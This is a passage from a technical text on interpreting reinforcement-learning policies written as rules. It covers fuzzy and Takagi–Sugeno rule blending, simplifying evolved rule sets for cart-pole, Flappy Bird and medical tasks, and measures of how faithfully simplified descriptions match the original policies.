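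Deleting the second rule makes m₁ cancel out of the average, which then equals +1 in every state. The cart gets a constant push of 7.6 newtons to the right, even when the pole is falling to the left. The remaining rule still has a readable antecedent about the pole leaning right, but the antecedent no longer affects the output.

The physics of cart and pole is symmetrical, so Hein and colleagues search for only half of the rules and construct the rest as mirror images. For a policy with two mirrored rules, the averaging formula reduces to

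action = tanh(αo × tanh(c₁s₁/σ₁² + c₂s₂/σ₂² + …))

The two fuzzy rules are a linear controller that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and limits the size of the total. The policy depends on a rule's centre c and width σ only through the ratio c/σ², so a rule centred on a lean of 0.2 with a width of 0.2 gives the same policy as one centred on 0.4 with a width of about 0.28. A reader who takes the centre as the angle at which the policy starts to act, or acts most strongly, would draw different conclusions from the two versions.

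### What the cart-pole policies achieved

Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, compared several controllers for this task. The learned ones all used the same 10,000 recorded transitions. Most of the methods trained or selected their policies on a neural network that imitates the cart and pole, and the researchers then tested the results on the actual benchmark. Lower penalties are better:

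| Controller | Penalty on the learned model | Penalty on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two fuzzy rules, four features | 2.02 | 2.72 |
| Two fuzzy rules, three features | 2.31 | 3.30 |
| Four or six fuzzy rules | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Evolved linear formula | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| Standard linear controller from control theory | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Neural network policy | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Planning with the model at every step | 1.25 | 4.20 |

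Two fuzzy rules did slightly better than the neural network policy on the benchmark, and tripling the number of rules added little. Hein and colleagues publish the fuzzy rules as plots of their curves, but the evolved linear formula is short enough to print:

push = 6.98θ + 2θ̇ + ρ + 0.94ρ̇

Here θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position, and a dot over either marks its rate of change. The formula scored 2.73 and the two-rule policy 2.72. If the two fuzzy rules are mirror images, as in the earlier work, then the formula and the policy are both linear controllers, and similar scores are expected.

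Dependence through time occurs in the linear formula as well as in rules. All four terms have the same sign, so when the cart is to the right of the centre, the position term pushes it further right. On its own, this term would drive the cart off the track. But a push to the right tips the pole to the left, and the angle terms, which have larger weights, then push the cart left to catch the pole, bringing the cart back towards the centre.

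In the last row of the table, planning with the learned model gave the lowest penalty on the model but one of the highest on the benchmark, which shows a risk in how these researchers obtained their policies. Hein and colleagues saw the same problem with fuzzy rules in the 2017 experiments. Models trained on 10,000 or fewer transitions wrongly predicted that a fallen pole could recover, and the search found rules that relied on this error. Such rules may look strange because of model errors that don't appear in the policy.

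Harder tasks tend to need more rules or more features. In the 2017 study, policies needed at least four rules to swing a pole up from any starting angle. *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the features and the number of rules. On a simulated industrial plant with three controls and 180 possible inputs, this method found policies that were smaller and slightly better than ones with a structure fixed in advance (a penalty of 5,635 against 5,700). On the swing-up task, where every feature matters, policies with a fixed structure usually did better.

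Hein and colleagues write of their two-rule policy for Mountain Car, "With some time for consideration, we were able to understand the policy's outputs". They worked from plots of how strongly each rule fired in chosen example states, so they were studying how the rules combined as well as the rules themselves. They had also designed the method. This is some evidence that a patient expert can follow two blended rules, but little evidence about whether anyone else can.

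### Why a blended rule may not describe local behaviour

Each rule in these policies has a constant consequent, so no single rule shows how the force changes as the pole leans further. That change comes entirely from blending the rules. These rules are the simplest case of *Takagi–Sugeno* rules, whose consequents can also be formulas, such as "IF the speed is about 10 m/s, THEN acceleration = 2 × throttle − 0.1 × speed". This formula appears to describe what happens near 10 m/s. Engineers would like to rely on such formulas because they often use these rules to model a machine and then design a controller for each rule separately.

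Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith (2000), in *On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models*, explain why this can fail. Their subject is models of physical systems, but part of the problem is purely mathematical and applies to any policy with the same form. Suppose two rules with the formulas f₁ and f₂ have shares w₁ and w₂ of the total firing strength. The output is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, and its slope is

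w₁f₁′ + w₂f₂′ + w₁′f₁ + w₂′f₂

The first two terms blend the slopes of the two rules. The last two arise because the shares change with the state, and neither rule contains them.

Changes in the rules' weights can make the blended output rise even when every rule's formula falls. Let f₁ = 1 − x and f₂ = 5 − x, and let the second rule's weight rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, with the first rule taking the rest. Both formulas fall by one for each unit of x, but the blended output is (1 − x)(1 − x) + x(5 − x) = 1 + 3x, which rises by three. Even near x = 0, where the first rule has nearly all the weight, its formula gives the wrong direction for the output.

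Shorten, Murray-Smith and colleagues (1998) show this effect in *On the interpretation of local models in blended multiple model structures*, using a helicopter model built from local models for speeds between hovering and 10 knots. When they included the extra terms, the stability properties of the whole model did not match those of the local models, even at the speeds the local models were built for. They conclude that a local model can safely be interpreted alone only where its share is close to 1 and, for this kind of slope, only where the share is also barely changing.

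A second problem arises away from equilibrium, in states that the system only passes through. Johansen and colleagues give three local models of a pendulum in mid-swing. All three are accurate close to the chosen state, because a constant term accounts for most of the movement there. Yet one model is stable and the other two are unstable. The three are hard to tell apart using data from that region, so a learning algorithm may return any of them, much as it may return either version of the mirrored cart-pole rule.

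The constant term can mislead a reader in another way. In a model of a car's speed, the throttle coefficient in one local formula suggests that the driver should open the throttle to slow down. Johansen and colleagues call this a misinterpretation. In that region the throttle has very little effect, and the constant term determines nearly all of the acceleration.

Such a defect can stay hidden for a long time. Shorten and colleagues modelled a rabbit muscle under electrical stimulation by blending six local models. The blended model predicted the muscle's force very well, although the fourth local model was unstable. The training pulses were randomly spaced, so the muscle never stayed in the fourth region long enough for the instability to show. Under steady pulses at 37 hertz it did stay there, and the predicted force drifted without limit. Replacing the unstable local model with a stable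 one and refitting the constants removed the drift and barely changed the predictions on the original data. Inspecting one local model by itself revealed a real fault that had not shown up in tests of the blended model, but the steady pulses were needed to show that the fault mattered.

Readable local formulas are still possible. Johansen and colleagues prove that, with enough rules and suitable fuzzy sets, a blended model can be accurate overall while each formula also describes its own region. The usual fitting methods adjust all the formulas together to reduce the overall error, without requiring each formula to describe its own region. Johansen and colleagues suggest fitting each formula mainly to data from its own region, or adding constraints. This can reduce overall accuracy somewhat. Johansen and Babuška (2002), in *On Multi-Objective Identification of Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Model Parameters*,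 treat this trade-off as a problem with two competing objectives.

### One rule and a default

The cart-pole policy that Shahrzad and colleagues evolved has no blending and almost no interaction between rules:

1. IF 0.11 × (cart velocity)³ < 0.87 × (pole angle), THEN push left.
2. Otherwise push right.

The first rule applies exactly when its stated condition is true. A conventional decision tree can only approximate the curved boundary between the two rules with a staircase of thresholds, and Shahrzad and colleagues show that four levels of branching are too few to do this well. This policy should be the easiest in the section to describe in words.

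The signs in this policy are hard to interpret. When the cart is nearly still, the velocity term is close to zero, and the policy pushes left whenever the angle is positive. The cart has to move towards the side the pole is leaning to, so the policy can only balance the pole if a positive angle means leaning left. Shahrzad and colleagues do not state their convention, but in the simulator they used, a positive angle normally means leaning right. Under that convention, the printed policy would push the cart out from under the pole. A misprint in one rule is unlikely to be the cause, because a second policy, which they evolved with a learned model of the task, has the same signs.

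There are two natural ways to make the policy work, and they give the velocity opposite roles:

- If the angle has the reverse sign, a cart that is moving right needs a larger lean to the left before the policy pushes left. Velocity then favours a push in the direction of travel, as in Hein and colleagues' linear formula.
- If the labels "left" and "right" are swapped, a cart that is moving right needs a larger lean to the right before the policy pushes right. Velocity then favours braking.

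So the policy can safely be described as pushing towards the side to which the pole leans, with a correction for the cart's velocity, though the direction of that correction is unclear from the published rule. Its size is clearer. With velocity in metres per second and the angle in radians, the correction shifts the angle at which the push changes direction by about 1 degree at a speed of 0.5, 7 degrees at a speed of 1 and 58 degrees at a speed of 2. The push therefore depends almost entirely on the angle at low speed but on the velocity at high speed, because the pole will have fallen long before it leans by 58 degrees.

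Even with the signs settled, the rule doesn't explain how the cart stays near the centre of the track, which the task also requires. The policy uses neither the cart's position nor the speed at which the pole is turning. Shahrzad and colleagues report that the policy keeps the pole up indefinitely from the standard test positions. A reader would have to work through the physics or run the simulation to find out why the cart doesn't drift off the track.

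## Rewriting a rule set for a human reader

Evolved rule sets usually contain more than a reader needs. Shahrzad and colleagues think evolution keeps redundant conditions because they make a working policy less likely to break when one of them changes at random. A reader can remove these conditions to make the policy easier to understand, but some edits that look harmless change what the policy does. The steps below are ordered roughly from safest to riskiest. The last column applies to decision lists.

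| Step | What to do | Where the action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the inference procedure | everywhere, since no rule changes |
| 2 | Delete rules that can never affect the action | everywhere, if the rules alone prove it |
| 3 | Delete conditions that the rest of the same rule implies | everywhere |
| 4 | Use known limits on the state to delete more | wherever the limits hold |
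| 5 | Write each rule's exceptions into it, or keep an explicit "otherwise" | everywhere |
| 6 | Group the rules by action | everywhere, if no rule moves past an overlapping rule with a different action |
| 7 | Name combinations of conditions that recur | everywhere, if each name has an exact definition |
| 8 | Compare the new rules with the old ones | in every state that the comparison covers |

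Some other common edits are approximations, such as rounding the numbers, loosely paraphrasing the conditions, and deleting rules that never fired on a sample of data.

### Shortening the Flappy Bird policy

In the game Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird through gaps in columns of pipes. Gravity pulls the bird down, and a flap pushes it up. The policy that Shahrzad and colleagues evolved for this game has three rules, with 20 conditions between them, and a default. They point out that much of the policy is redundant but do not print a reduced version.

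The policy uses these features:

- y is the bird's vertical position and v its vertical velocity.
- d is the distance to the next pipe.
- T and B are the top and bottom edges of the gap in the next pipe.
- T′ and B′ are the same edges for the pipe after that.

Step 1 is easy here because, according to the paper, the first matching rule determines the action. Rules 1 and 2 give the action "flap", while rule 3 and the default give "don't flap". Rule 3 and its five conditions can therefore be removed, because only the default follows it and the default gives the same action. If rule 3 came first, it would have to stay as an exception to rules 1 and 2.

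Next come the conditions. This table takes the nine conditions of rule 1 in order and solves each for a single feature:

| Printed condition | Equivalent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99d < 0.93B′ | d < 0.94B′ | delete: the next condition implies it |
| 0.99d < 0.83B′ | d < 0.84B′ | keep |
| 0.98y ≤ 0.78B | y ≤ 0.80B | delete: the next condition implies it |
| 0.95y ≤ 0.65B | y ≤ 0.68B | keep |
| 0.76v > −0.98 | v > −1.29 | keep |
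| 0.47B′ > 0.82v | v < 0.57B′ | delete: always true in the game |
| 0.41y ≤ 0.78B | y ≤ 1.90B | delete: y ≤ 0.68B implies it |
| 0.26T < 0.76y | y > 0.34T | keep |
| 0.17T ≤ 84.48 | T ≤ 497 | delete: always true in the game |

The paper prints the range of T next to the last condition. T is never above 192, so the condition's limit of 497 excludes nothing. Shahrzad and colleagues' system is supposed to remove conditions that are always true, but it evidently left this one in.

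Interpreting the condition v < 0.57B′ requires information from outside the paper. The printed range for a gap's bottom edge starts at 0, and with B′ = 0 the condition would fail whenever the bird was falling. The actual limits are in the PyGame Learning Environment's *Source code for ple.games.flappybird*, which is part of the game collection that Shahrzad and colleagues cite. In this code, the bottom edge lies between 125 and 292, and the velocity never exceeds 10. Since 0.57B′ is therefore at least 71, the condition always holds.

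Rule 2 shares five of rule 1's conditions, including y ≤ 0.68B and v > −1.29, and adds one of its own, d < 3.37B. Rule 1 requires d < 0.84B′, and the limits on the pipes keep B′ at or below 292, so rule 1 applies only at distances below 245. The same limits keep B at or above 125, so rule 2's added condition holds at every distance below 421. Any state that matches rule 1 therefore also matches rule 2, and both rules have the same action, flap, so rule 1 is redundant.

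Rule 2's limit on distance is also unnecessary during play. The first pipe starts 231 pixels plus its own width ahead of the bird, and the next pipe is never further away than this as long as the program keeps the pipes in the order it created them. The limit could matter only if a pipe were more than 190 pixels wide, but pipes that wide would overlap, because neighbouring pipes start 144 pixels apart. This argument depends on how the game unfolds as well as on the range of each feature. If someone placed the bird 500 pixels from a pipe by hand, the two versions could behave differently.

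What remains is very short:

1. IF 0.95y ≤ 0.65B and 0.76v > −0.98, THEN flap.
2. Otherwise do not flap.

The policy now has two conditions instead of 20. Rounding the first one to y ≤ 0.68B would change the policy slightly. For example, at y = 199 and B = 292, the printed condition is true but the rounded one is false. The velocity condition can be simplified exactly. Velocities are whole numbers at the game's normal frame rate, so v > −1.29 is equivalent to v ≥ −1.

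The order of deletions can affect the result, as Siala and colleagues note. For example, three rules might give the same action for battery levels of 20–50%, 40–70% and 20–70%. Deleting the 20–70% rule first leaves two rules that are both needed, but deleting the other two leaves only one. Similarly, if two conditions imply each other, either can be deleted, but not both.

### Putting the result into words

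The PyGame Learning Environment measures y from the top of the screen, so a small y means that the bird is high. Upward velocities are negative, and a flap sets the velocity to −8. A reader could easily mistake a small y for a bird near the ground, where flapping makes sense, and describe the shortened policy as "flap when the bird is low and no longer rising".

The printed policy therefore flaps when the bird is *above* a certain line and is either falling or has nearly stopped rising. It lets the bird drop when the bird is below the line. The line is 68% of the way from the top of the screen to the bottom edge of the next gap, which puts it between 86 and 200 pixels from the top.

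This policy cannot work. The bird starts at y = 256 with an automatic flap, which lifts it to y = 212. That is still below the line wherever the gap is, so the policy never flaps. The bird hits the ground just over a second after the start, before it reaches the first pipe.

Yet Shahrzad and colleagues present the rules as an example of a perfect solution, which survives ten two-minute episodes. The printed ranges for the pipes match coordinates that increase downwards. An earlier version of the paper has the same comparison signs, so a late misprint is unlikely. The program they ran must have differed from the printed rules or from this version of the game, perhaps in the coordinates or the action labels. Until someone finds the difference, nobody can describe what the successful policy did.

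"The next pipe" may not be the nearest one. The game's code sorts the pipes by distance but then discards the sorted list, so it sometimes reports the pipe after the nearest as the next one.

Comparing the two-condition version with the printed rules would not have revealed that the printed rules fail, because the two agree in every state that can occur. Only running the game reveals the failure. A check on a rewritten policy therefore needs to compare both its actions with the original's and its return with the published figure.

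### Exceptions inside each rule, or an "otherwise"

The Flappy Bird policy has only one rule and a default, so a writer doesn't have to decide whether to spell out exceptions. In a longer decision list, a writer can state in each rule which cases the earlier rules already cover. This lets readers understand each rule on its own, but the text quickly gets longer as rules are added.

Suppose three earlier rules have 3, 2 and 4 conditions. A state reaches the fourth rule only if it fails all three, and it can fail a rule by violating any one of its conditions. There are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 ways to do this:

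(¬a₁ or ¬a₂ or ¬a₃) and (¬b₁ or ¬b₂) and (¬c₁ or ¬c₂ or ¬c₃ or ¬c₄)

If the new version can join conditions within a rule only with "and", the fourth rule can become as many as 24 rules, each with three extra conditions. With ten earlier rules of three conditions each, the maximum is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The real number is often lower because some combinations contain contradictory conditions and others merge. For instance, two conditions on battery level may combine into one range.

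Rule 6 of the blood-pressure list predicts Normal when the current mean pressure is below 97.53 mmHg. The five rules above it have 2, 3, 1, 1 and 3 conditions, so a fully self-contained version of rule 6 could need up to 18 rules. But rule 2 also predicts Normal, so a description of when the list predicts Normal doesn't need to exclude the patients rule 2 covers, and the maximum falls to six.

An even shorter option is to write out the simple exclusions and refer to the complicated ones by number: "Predict Normal if the mean is now between 72.75 and 97.53 and was at least 73.10 ten minutes ago, unless rule 1 or rule 5 applies." This sentence is exact, and the reader has to look up only rules 1 and 5.

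### Layers of exceptions

Another option is to keep the exceptions separate and show which rule each belongs to. A *default hierarchy*, the layers of rules and exceptions that Holland hoped for, has this structure. For the warehouse robot, the general rule might be "continue along the route", and "pick up the parcel if one is within reach" might be an exception to it.

In Holland's systems, though, the layers come only from the rules' bids, which a reader cannot see in the wording. Rewriting such a system with "otherwise" is exact only if the specific rule always wins, and it may lose if a lottery picks the winner. The rewrite also stops being exact if further learning changes the bids.

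*Ripple-down rules*, a method that Paul Compton and his colleagues devised for expert systems, make the layers explicit. When the system gives a wrong answer, an expert adds an exception directly beneath the rule that gave it. The exception's condition must separate the new case from the earlier case that the rule was written for. The program checks an exception only after its parent rule has matched, so the correction cannot affect cases that the parent does not match.

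For the robot, the layers look like this:

- Continue along the route.
  - Except if a parcel is within reach: pick it up.
    - Except if the battery is below 20%: drive to the charger.
  - Except if the battery is below 20%: drive to the charger.

To find out when the robot picks up a parcel, a reader needs only the parcel rule, the exception beneath it and the general rule above it. However, the battery condition appears twice. If a writer left out the last line, a robot with a low battery and no parcel nearby would continue along its route. In a decision list, one battery rule at the top covers both cases, but anyone reading a lower rule has to remember it.

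As a rough guide, an exception that applies to nearly every rule, such as a low battery, belongs once at the top of the rule set. An exception to a single rule is easier to find beneath that rule.

### Grouping by action and naming combinations

Readers often want to know everything that leads to one action, but a learned list may scatter the rules for that action. In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) suggest sorting rules by outcome, so that a reader can see which features go with which outcome. They also suggest a table with one column per feature, so that conditions on the same feature line up. In their experiment, which did not test sorting, readers worked much faster with the columns and were no less accurate.

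Yuan and colleagues considered only unordered rules, but sorting the rules in a decision list can change the policy. Rules 3 and 4 of the blood-pressure list are adjacent and both predict Low, so a writer can join them with "or". Rule 1 also predicts Low, but rule 2, which comes between them, predicts Normal. Moving rules 3 and 4 up to join rule 1 would change the prediction for every patient who matches rule 2 and either rule 3 or rule 4, but not rule 1. Before moving a rule past another, a writer has to check that the two give the same output or can never match the same state. In fuzzy policies, even joining adjacent rules with "or" can change the action, as happened with the merged rule in Mountain Car.

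Naming is safer because it only replaces a group of conditions with a label. One of the medical rule sets that Shahrzad and colleagues evolved, which recommends interventions for heart-failure patients, contains this condition in 15 of its first 41 rules:

0.46 × smoking ≤ 0.50 × diabetes

If each feature is either 0 or 1, the condition fails only for a smoker without diabetes. A writer could define "non-diabetic smoker" once and replace all 15 comparisons with "not a non-diabetic smoker". The name helps because it describes something a doctor would recognise, unlike the invented predicate pred1 in Jiang and Luo's block-stacking policy.

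### Why a safe deletion can become unsafe

The deletions in the Flappy Bird policy depend on the first matching rule determining the action. In this example, the strongest matching rule determines it instead, and the three rules have invented strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. All three rules match when the bird is at y = 150 with zero velocity, the next pipe is 140 pixels away with a gap from 150 to 250, and the gap after that runs from 100 to 200.

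| Rules in the policy | First match | Highest strength | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | flap | flap (0.6 against 0.5) | flap (1.0 against 0.5) |
| 2 and 3 | flap | do not flap (0.4 against 0.5) | do not flap (0.4 against 0.5) |

Rule 2 still covers every case that rule 1 covers, but under the other two procedures rule 1 also contributed its strength, and rule 2 is too weak to replace it.

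Deleting rule 3 is unsafe too. If the second gap is moved up so that it runs from 50 to 150, rule 1 no longer matches. Rule 3 then beats rule 2, so the bird does not flap, but it would if rule 3 were deleted. Under first match, rule 3 only repeated the default, but here it also overrides rule 2.

Whether a rule can be deleted safely depends on how the policy combines its rules. When the strongest matching rule decides, a writer can delete a rule if, in every state it matches, some other rule with the same action and at least the same strength also matches. In a vote, if two rules propose the same action and match exactly the same states, a writer can delete one and add its weight to the other. Rules 1 and 2 can't be merged this way, because rule 2 also matches states that rule 1 does not, and the added weight would count there too.

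Deleting a condition that is implied by a rule's other conditions does not change which states the rule matches, so it is safe under most procedures. In a Holland-style system, however, rules with more specific conditions bid more, so the deletion may lower the rule's bid and is not always safe. In a fuzzy system that multiplies memberships, deleting a condition with a membership of 0.9 raises the rule's firing strength from 0.72 to 0.8.

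### Deleting rules that a sample never used

Shahrzad and colleagues compressed the heart-failure rules in this way. Each rule recommends acting on either ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, or serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function. When several rules match, the policy follows the one with the largest coefficient.

The original set had 47 rules, including the default. The researchers counted how often each rule applied across 300 samples and deleted the rules that never applied. That left 29 rules, of which about four were active for a typical patient. The researchers call the smaller set "functionally equivalent" to the original.

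This method can show only that the two rule sets agree on the 300 samples. Even if none of the 18 deleted rules matched any of those samples, together they could still match up to about 1% of new patients (the upper limit at 95% confidence), assuming new patients resemble the old ones. Some of those patients might get a different recommendation. That may be acceptable in a summary, but readers often most want to know about the rare cases.

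The printed rules also cast doubt on the claim of equivalence. Rule 2 of the original set applies if 0.08 × platelets ≤ 0.45, which is true for every patient because platelet counts are scaled from 0 to 1. It recommends ejection fraction with a coefficient of 0.59, while no recommendation for serum creatinine has a coefficient above 0.13. If the largest coefficient determines the recommendation, the 47 rules recommend ejection fraction for every patient, and the default, which recommends serum creatinine, can never apply.

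The compressed set omits rule 2, as if it had never been used, and records that the default applied ten times. Rules 14 and 30 have the same condition and recommendation, yet their counts are 108 and 103, and both rules remain in the compressed set. The paper describes the counter as measuring how often a rule's condition is true, so either it measures something else or the printed rules are not quite the ones that ran. Either way, someone would have to run the two sets side by side to find out whether they are equivalent.

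### A plain-text version for physicians

In the last stage of a rewrite, conditions become ordinary sentences. A domain expert put the diabetes rules into plain English, removed their redundancies, and judged the policy meaningful.

Most of the conditions compare two indicators that are either 0 or 1, as the newborn rule does, and they are just as easy to misread. Rule 4, for example, requires "court or law admission ≥ 1.045 × circulatory diagnosis", which holds exactly for the patients *without* a circulatory diagnosis. Working through all six rules in this way gives the following comparison:

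| Rule | Patients who match the printed rule | Patients in the expert's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody, since it requires an indicator above 33 | those with a respiratory problem and no tumour |
| 2 | everyone except those aged 10 to 20 | everyone except those aged 60 to 70 |
| 3 | everyone except those with a digestive first diagnosis and no diabetes as second diagnosis | those with a diabetes diagnosis |
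| 4 | those without a circulatory third diagnosis | those with a circulatory diagnosis |
| 5 | everyone except newborn admissions | newborn admissions |
| 6 | those who are not aged 30 to 40, newborn, Asian or sent by a court, have no musculoskeletal third diagnosis and, if Hispanic, came through the emergency room | those aged 30 to 60 who have a musculoskeletal diagnosis, are not Asian, were not sent by a court and came in as an emergency |

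All six translations are wrong, although two of the five conditions in the sixth are translated correctly, so the misreading of the newborn rule was not an isolated error. The expert approved the policy in the right-hand column, which differs from the policy that evolution produced.

Rule 6 matters most for the paper's argument. Shahrzad and colleagues use it to show that readable rules expose possible racial bias, pointing to its condition about Asian patients, which they consider medically justified. But the printed rule has a second condition about ethnicity. A Hispanic patient matches only after an emergency admission, while other patients can match with or without one. The plain-text version reduces this condition to "was admitted in emergency", so a doctor checking the text for bias would not find the reference to ethnicity.

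The translation also leaves out the inference procedure. A 65-year-old who has diabetes as a second diagnosis, no circulatory diagnosis and an ordinary admission matches rules 2, 3, 4 and 5, which recommend four different treatments. The policy chooses among them using coefficients that neither the printed rules nor the plain text includes. Under the printed rules, only a newborn admission aged between 10 and 20 could reach the text's final instruction, "If none of the above prescribe Glipizide", although its wording suggests a common fallback.

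Shahrzad and colleagues suggest that large language models could translate rules into plain language in future. A program can check any translation by turning each sentence back into conditions and comparing them with the original rule. Rule 6, the longest of the diabetes rules, uses twelve indicators, so there are only 4,096 combinations to try.

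## What is lost when a policy is described more simply

A simplified description of a whole policy is harder to check than the translation of a single rule because errors can enter at two steps. Researchers often fit rules to imitate a neural network, and the rules may imitate it badly. Someone may then put the rules into plainer words, and the words may misstate the rules. Success at one step is no evidence of success at the other, and published experiments nearly always measure the first.

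### Three measures of faithfulness

Let π be the original policy and d the description, and assume that d gives one action for every state. Researchers can then compare the two in three ways:

1. Agreement over all states: the share of possible states in which d(s) = π(s).
2. Agreement over visited states: the share of steps at which d(s) = π(s) while π controls the agent.
3. Return when executed: the return that d earns when it controls the agent itself, compared with the return of π.

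Edits that never change the action, like most of those in the Flappy Bird rewrite, lose nothing on any of these measures. Other edits can score well on one and badly on another. The four-rule FrozenLake list from the section on discrete control is small enough to show this. On ice that isn't slippery, an agent that starts in the top left corner crosses six of the eleven ice cells and reaches the goal, for an undiscounted return of 1. Here are three descriptions of that policy:

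- A copies the list, but gives the rows in rule 1 as "0 or 1" instead of "0 to 2".
- B is "Go down in column 2 of rows 0 to 2. Otherwise go right."
- C is "Go down in column 0 of rows 0 and 1, and in column 2 of row 2. Otherwise go right."

| Description | Agreement, all cells | Agreement, visited cells | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 11 (91%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 |
| B | 7 of 11 (64%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1 |
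| C | 7 of 11 (64%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 1 |

A has only one error, but it sends the agent into a hole. B takes a different route to the goal that is just as short. C describes the policy's route perfectly but is wrong in four of the five cells outside it.

Most experiments use the second measure. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that most simplified models only have to match the original on a finite set of examples. A high score on such a set can mean very little if the policy rarely varies its action. *ReShap* (2026) reports agreement for simplified models of game-playing agents, but in two of the games one agent's recordings contained only a single action, so a rule that always chose that action would match those recordings 100% of the time.

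### How one wrong action spreads

C works perfectly only as long as the agent stays on the visited cells. If the ice is slippery, the agent may slip from the top left corner into column 1. Under the policy it would go left and rejoin its route, but under C it goes right along the top row. If it reaches column 3, it keeps walking into the wall until it slips into the hole below.

A wrong action, like a slip, can take the agent to a state that the original policy would not have reached. Nobody has compared the description with the policy in that state, and further mistakes become more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this change in the states the agent meets *covariate shift*.

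Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, each correct step earns one point, and the description errs on 1% of the states the policy visits. If each mistake loses only that step's point, an agent following the description loses one point per episode on average. If the agent never recovers from its first mistake, the average loss is about 37 points.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measured both agreement and return. They recorded a trained network for at least 10,000 steps on each task and sorted each feature's values into levels such as "low" and "high". Their program then grouped similar states and listed the conditions common under each action, in sentences of the form "I do this when…".

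They tested the sentences by turning them back into rules. Each condition got a weight, which in most tests was the share of matching steps at which the network had taken the rule's action. They then chose the action with the highest total weight, using the nearest condition when a state matched none.

For cart-pole balancing, the rules agreed with the network on 73% of the recorded steps but earned only 17% of the highest score in the experiment. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes in critical states can decide the outcome. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rules to policies with continuous actions, similarly suggests that its results were weaker on a pendulum task because small differences in force strongly affect stability.

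More agreement did not always bring a higher return. Terra and colleagues also tested four versions of their rules on a simulated telephone network, where the agents tilt antennas:

| Agreement with the neural network | Reward (the neural network earned 11.08) |
|---|---|
| 80.2% | 10.10 |
| 78.9% | 9.94 |
| 72.0% | 10.54 |
| 70.4% | 10.88 |

The differences in reward are small, and the simulation took a lot of computation, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Still, the version with the highest agreement did not earn the highest reward.

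### What short rules leave out

Some disagreements between a policy and its simpler description are harmless because several actions are equally good. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) uses this to find shorter rules. It accepts any action whose probability under the trained policy is at least 90% of the highest probability. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, the first two actions are acceptable. Its version of the CN2 rule learner treats a rule as correct wherever it gives an acceptable action.

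One example of the method uses a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. Standard CN2 had to work from one of the two, picked at random for each cell, and produced a patchwork of rules. The new version of CN2 found only two rules, which take the agent right to the last column and then up.

These two rules don't account for a patch of mud in the middle of the grid, where the agent loses 10 points for each muddy cell. A second stage adds exceptions for the mud and brings the list to seven rules. One of them is "IF x ≤ 18 and y = 9, THEN go down". It matches 19 cells, but the rules above it already cover all but one, which is near the mud. Someone who read this rule alone would expect the agent to move away from the goal in almost every cell of the row.

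Coppens and colleagues then applied the method to an agent that plays a level of a Mario game. The first stage produced ten rules, seven of which make Mario jump. Jumping is most often the best action, but Mario has to move right to finish the level, and an agent following the ten rules plays badly. In the second stage, the neural network played an episode while the program recorded where the rules would have led to a different action. A new search then split the rules that caused these errors. For example, a jump rule with two conditions gained a seven-condition exception that makes Mario move right.

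Over 50 episodes, the refined rules earned about as much as the network. The network controls the agent during the repair, so the program can find errors only in states that the network visits. That seems to have been enough for this level. Coppens and colleagues don't report how many rules the refined list has, so we can't tell whether it is as short as the earlier list, which played badly.

A short summary can also contain accurate rules that rarely apply. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) summarises a trained agent that crosses a five-by-five grid with lava in it. The agent reached the goal in 97% of 1,500 test episodes. One group of rules predicts whether the agent will turn or go forward, with 80% accuracy. If they predict a turn, a second group predicts the direction, with 84% accuracy.

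One rule in the second group predicts a right turn when the goal is on the agent's right, and it matched the agent's behaviour every time. But the first group predicts a turn only if there is lava or a wall ahead. So when the floor ahead is clear, the summary predicts that the agent will walk straight past the goal. Running the summary as a policy would have revealed this, but McCarthy and colleagues never did so.

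The rule for walls shows another weakness of counting visited states. When the agent faced a wall, it turned only 58% of the time. In some failed episodes it got stuck until time ran out, and an agent stuck facing a wall adds the same state to the data at every step. A few such episodes could account for much of the disagreement.

Shortening rules need not reduce performance, as with the Mountain Car policies that stopped improving beyond a complexity of 5. Kodavanti and colleagues found much the same for the rule sets they evolved to imitate neural networks in medical classification, where, unlike in control, a wrong answer for one patient does not affect which patient comes next. They trained networks on patients with typical measurements, then evolved rules over 200 generations, either for agreement with the network alone or for agreement and fewer conditions together. These are averages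 over ten runs, with typical patients defined as those in the middle 80% of the data:

| Dataset | Conditions, agreement only | Conditions, both goals | Accuracy, agreement only | Accuracy, both goals | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 74.9% |

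With the second goal, the rule sets had about 95% fewer conditions and almost the same accuracy. They probably also lost most of the interaction between rules, because they decide by a weighted vote and a set with one or two conditions has very little to add up.

### When rules lose their weights

In other cases the simplification gets the interaction wrong. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) trained networks whose units behave roughly like "and" and "or", so that a program can convert them into logical rules. The program first removes connections that make little or no difference to the behaviour. It then replaces each remaining weight with −6, 0 or 6, which keeps the weight's sign but discards its size.

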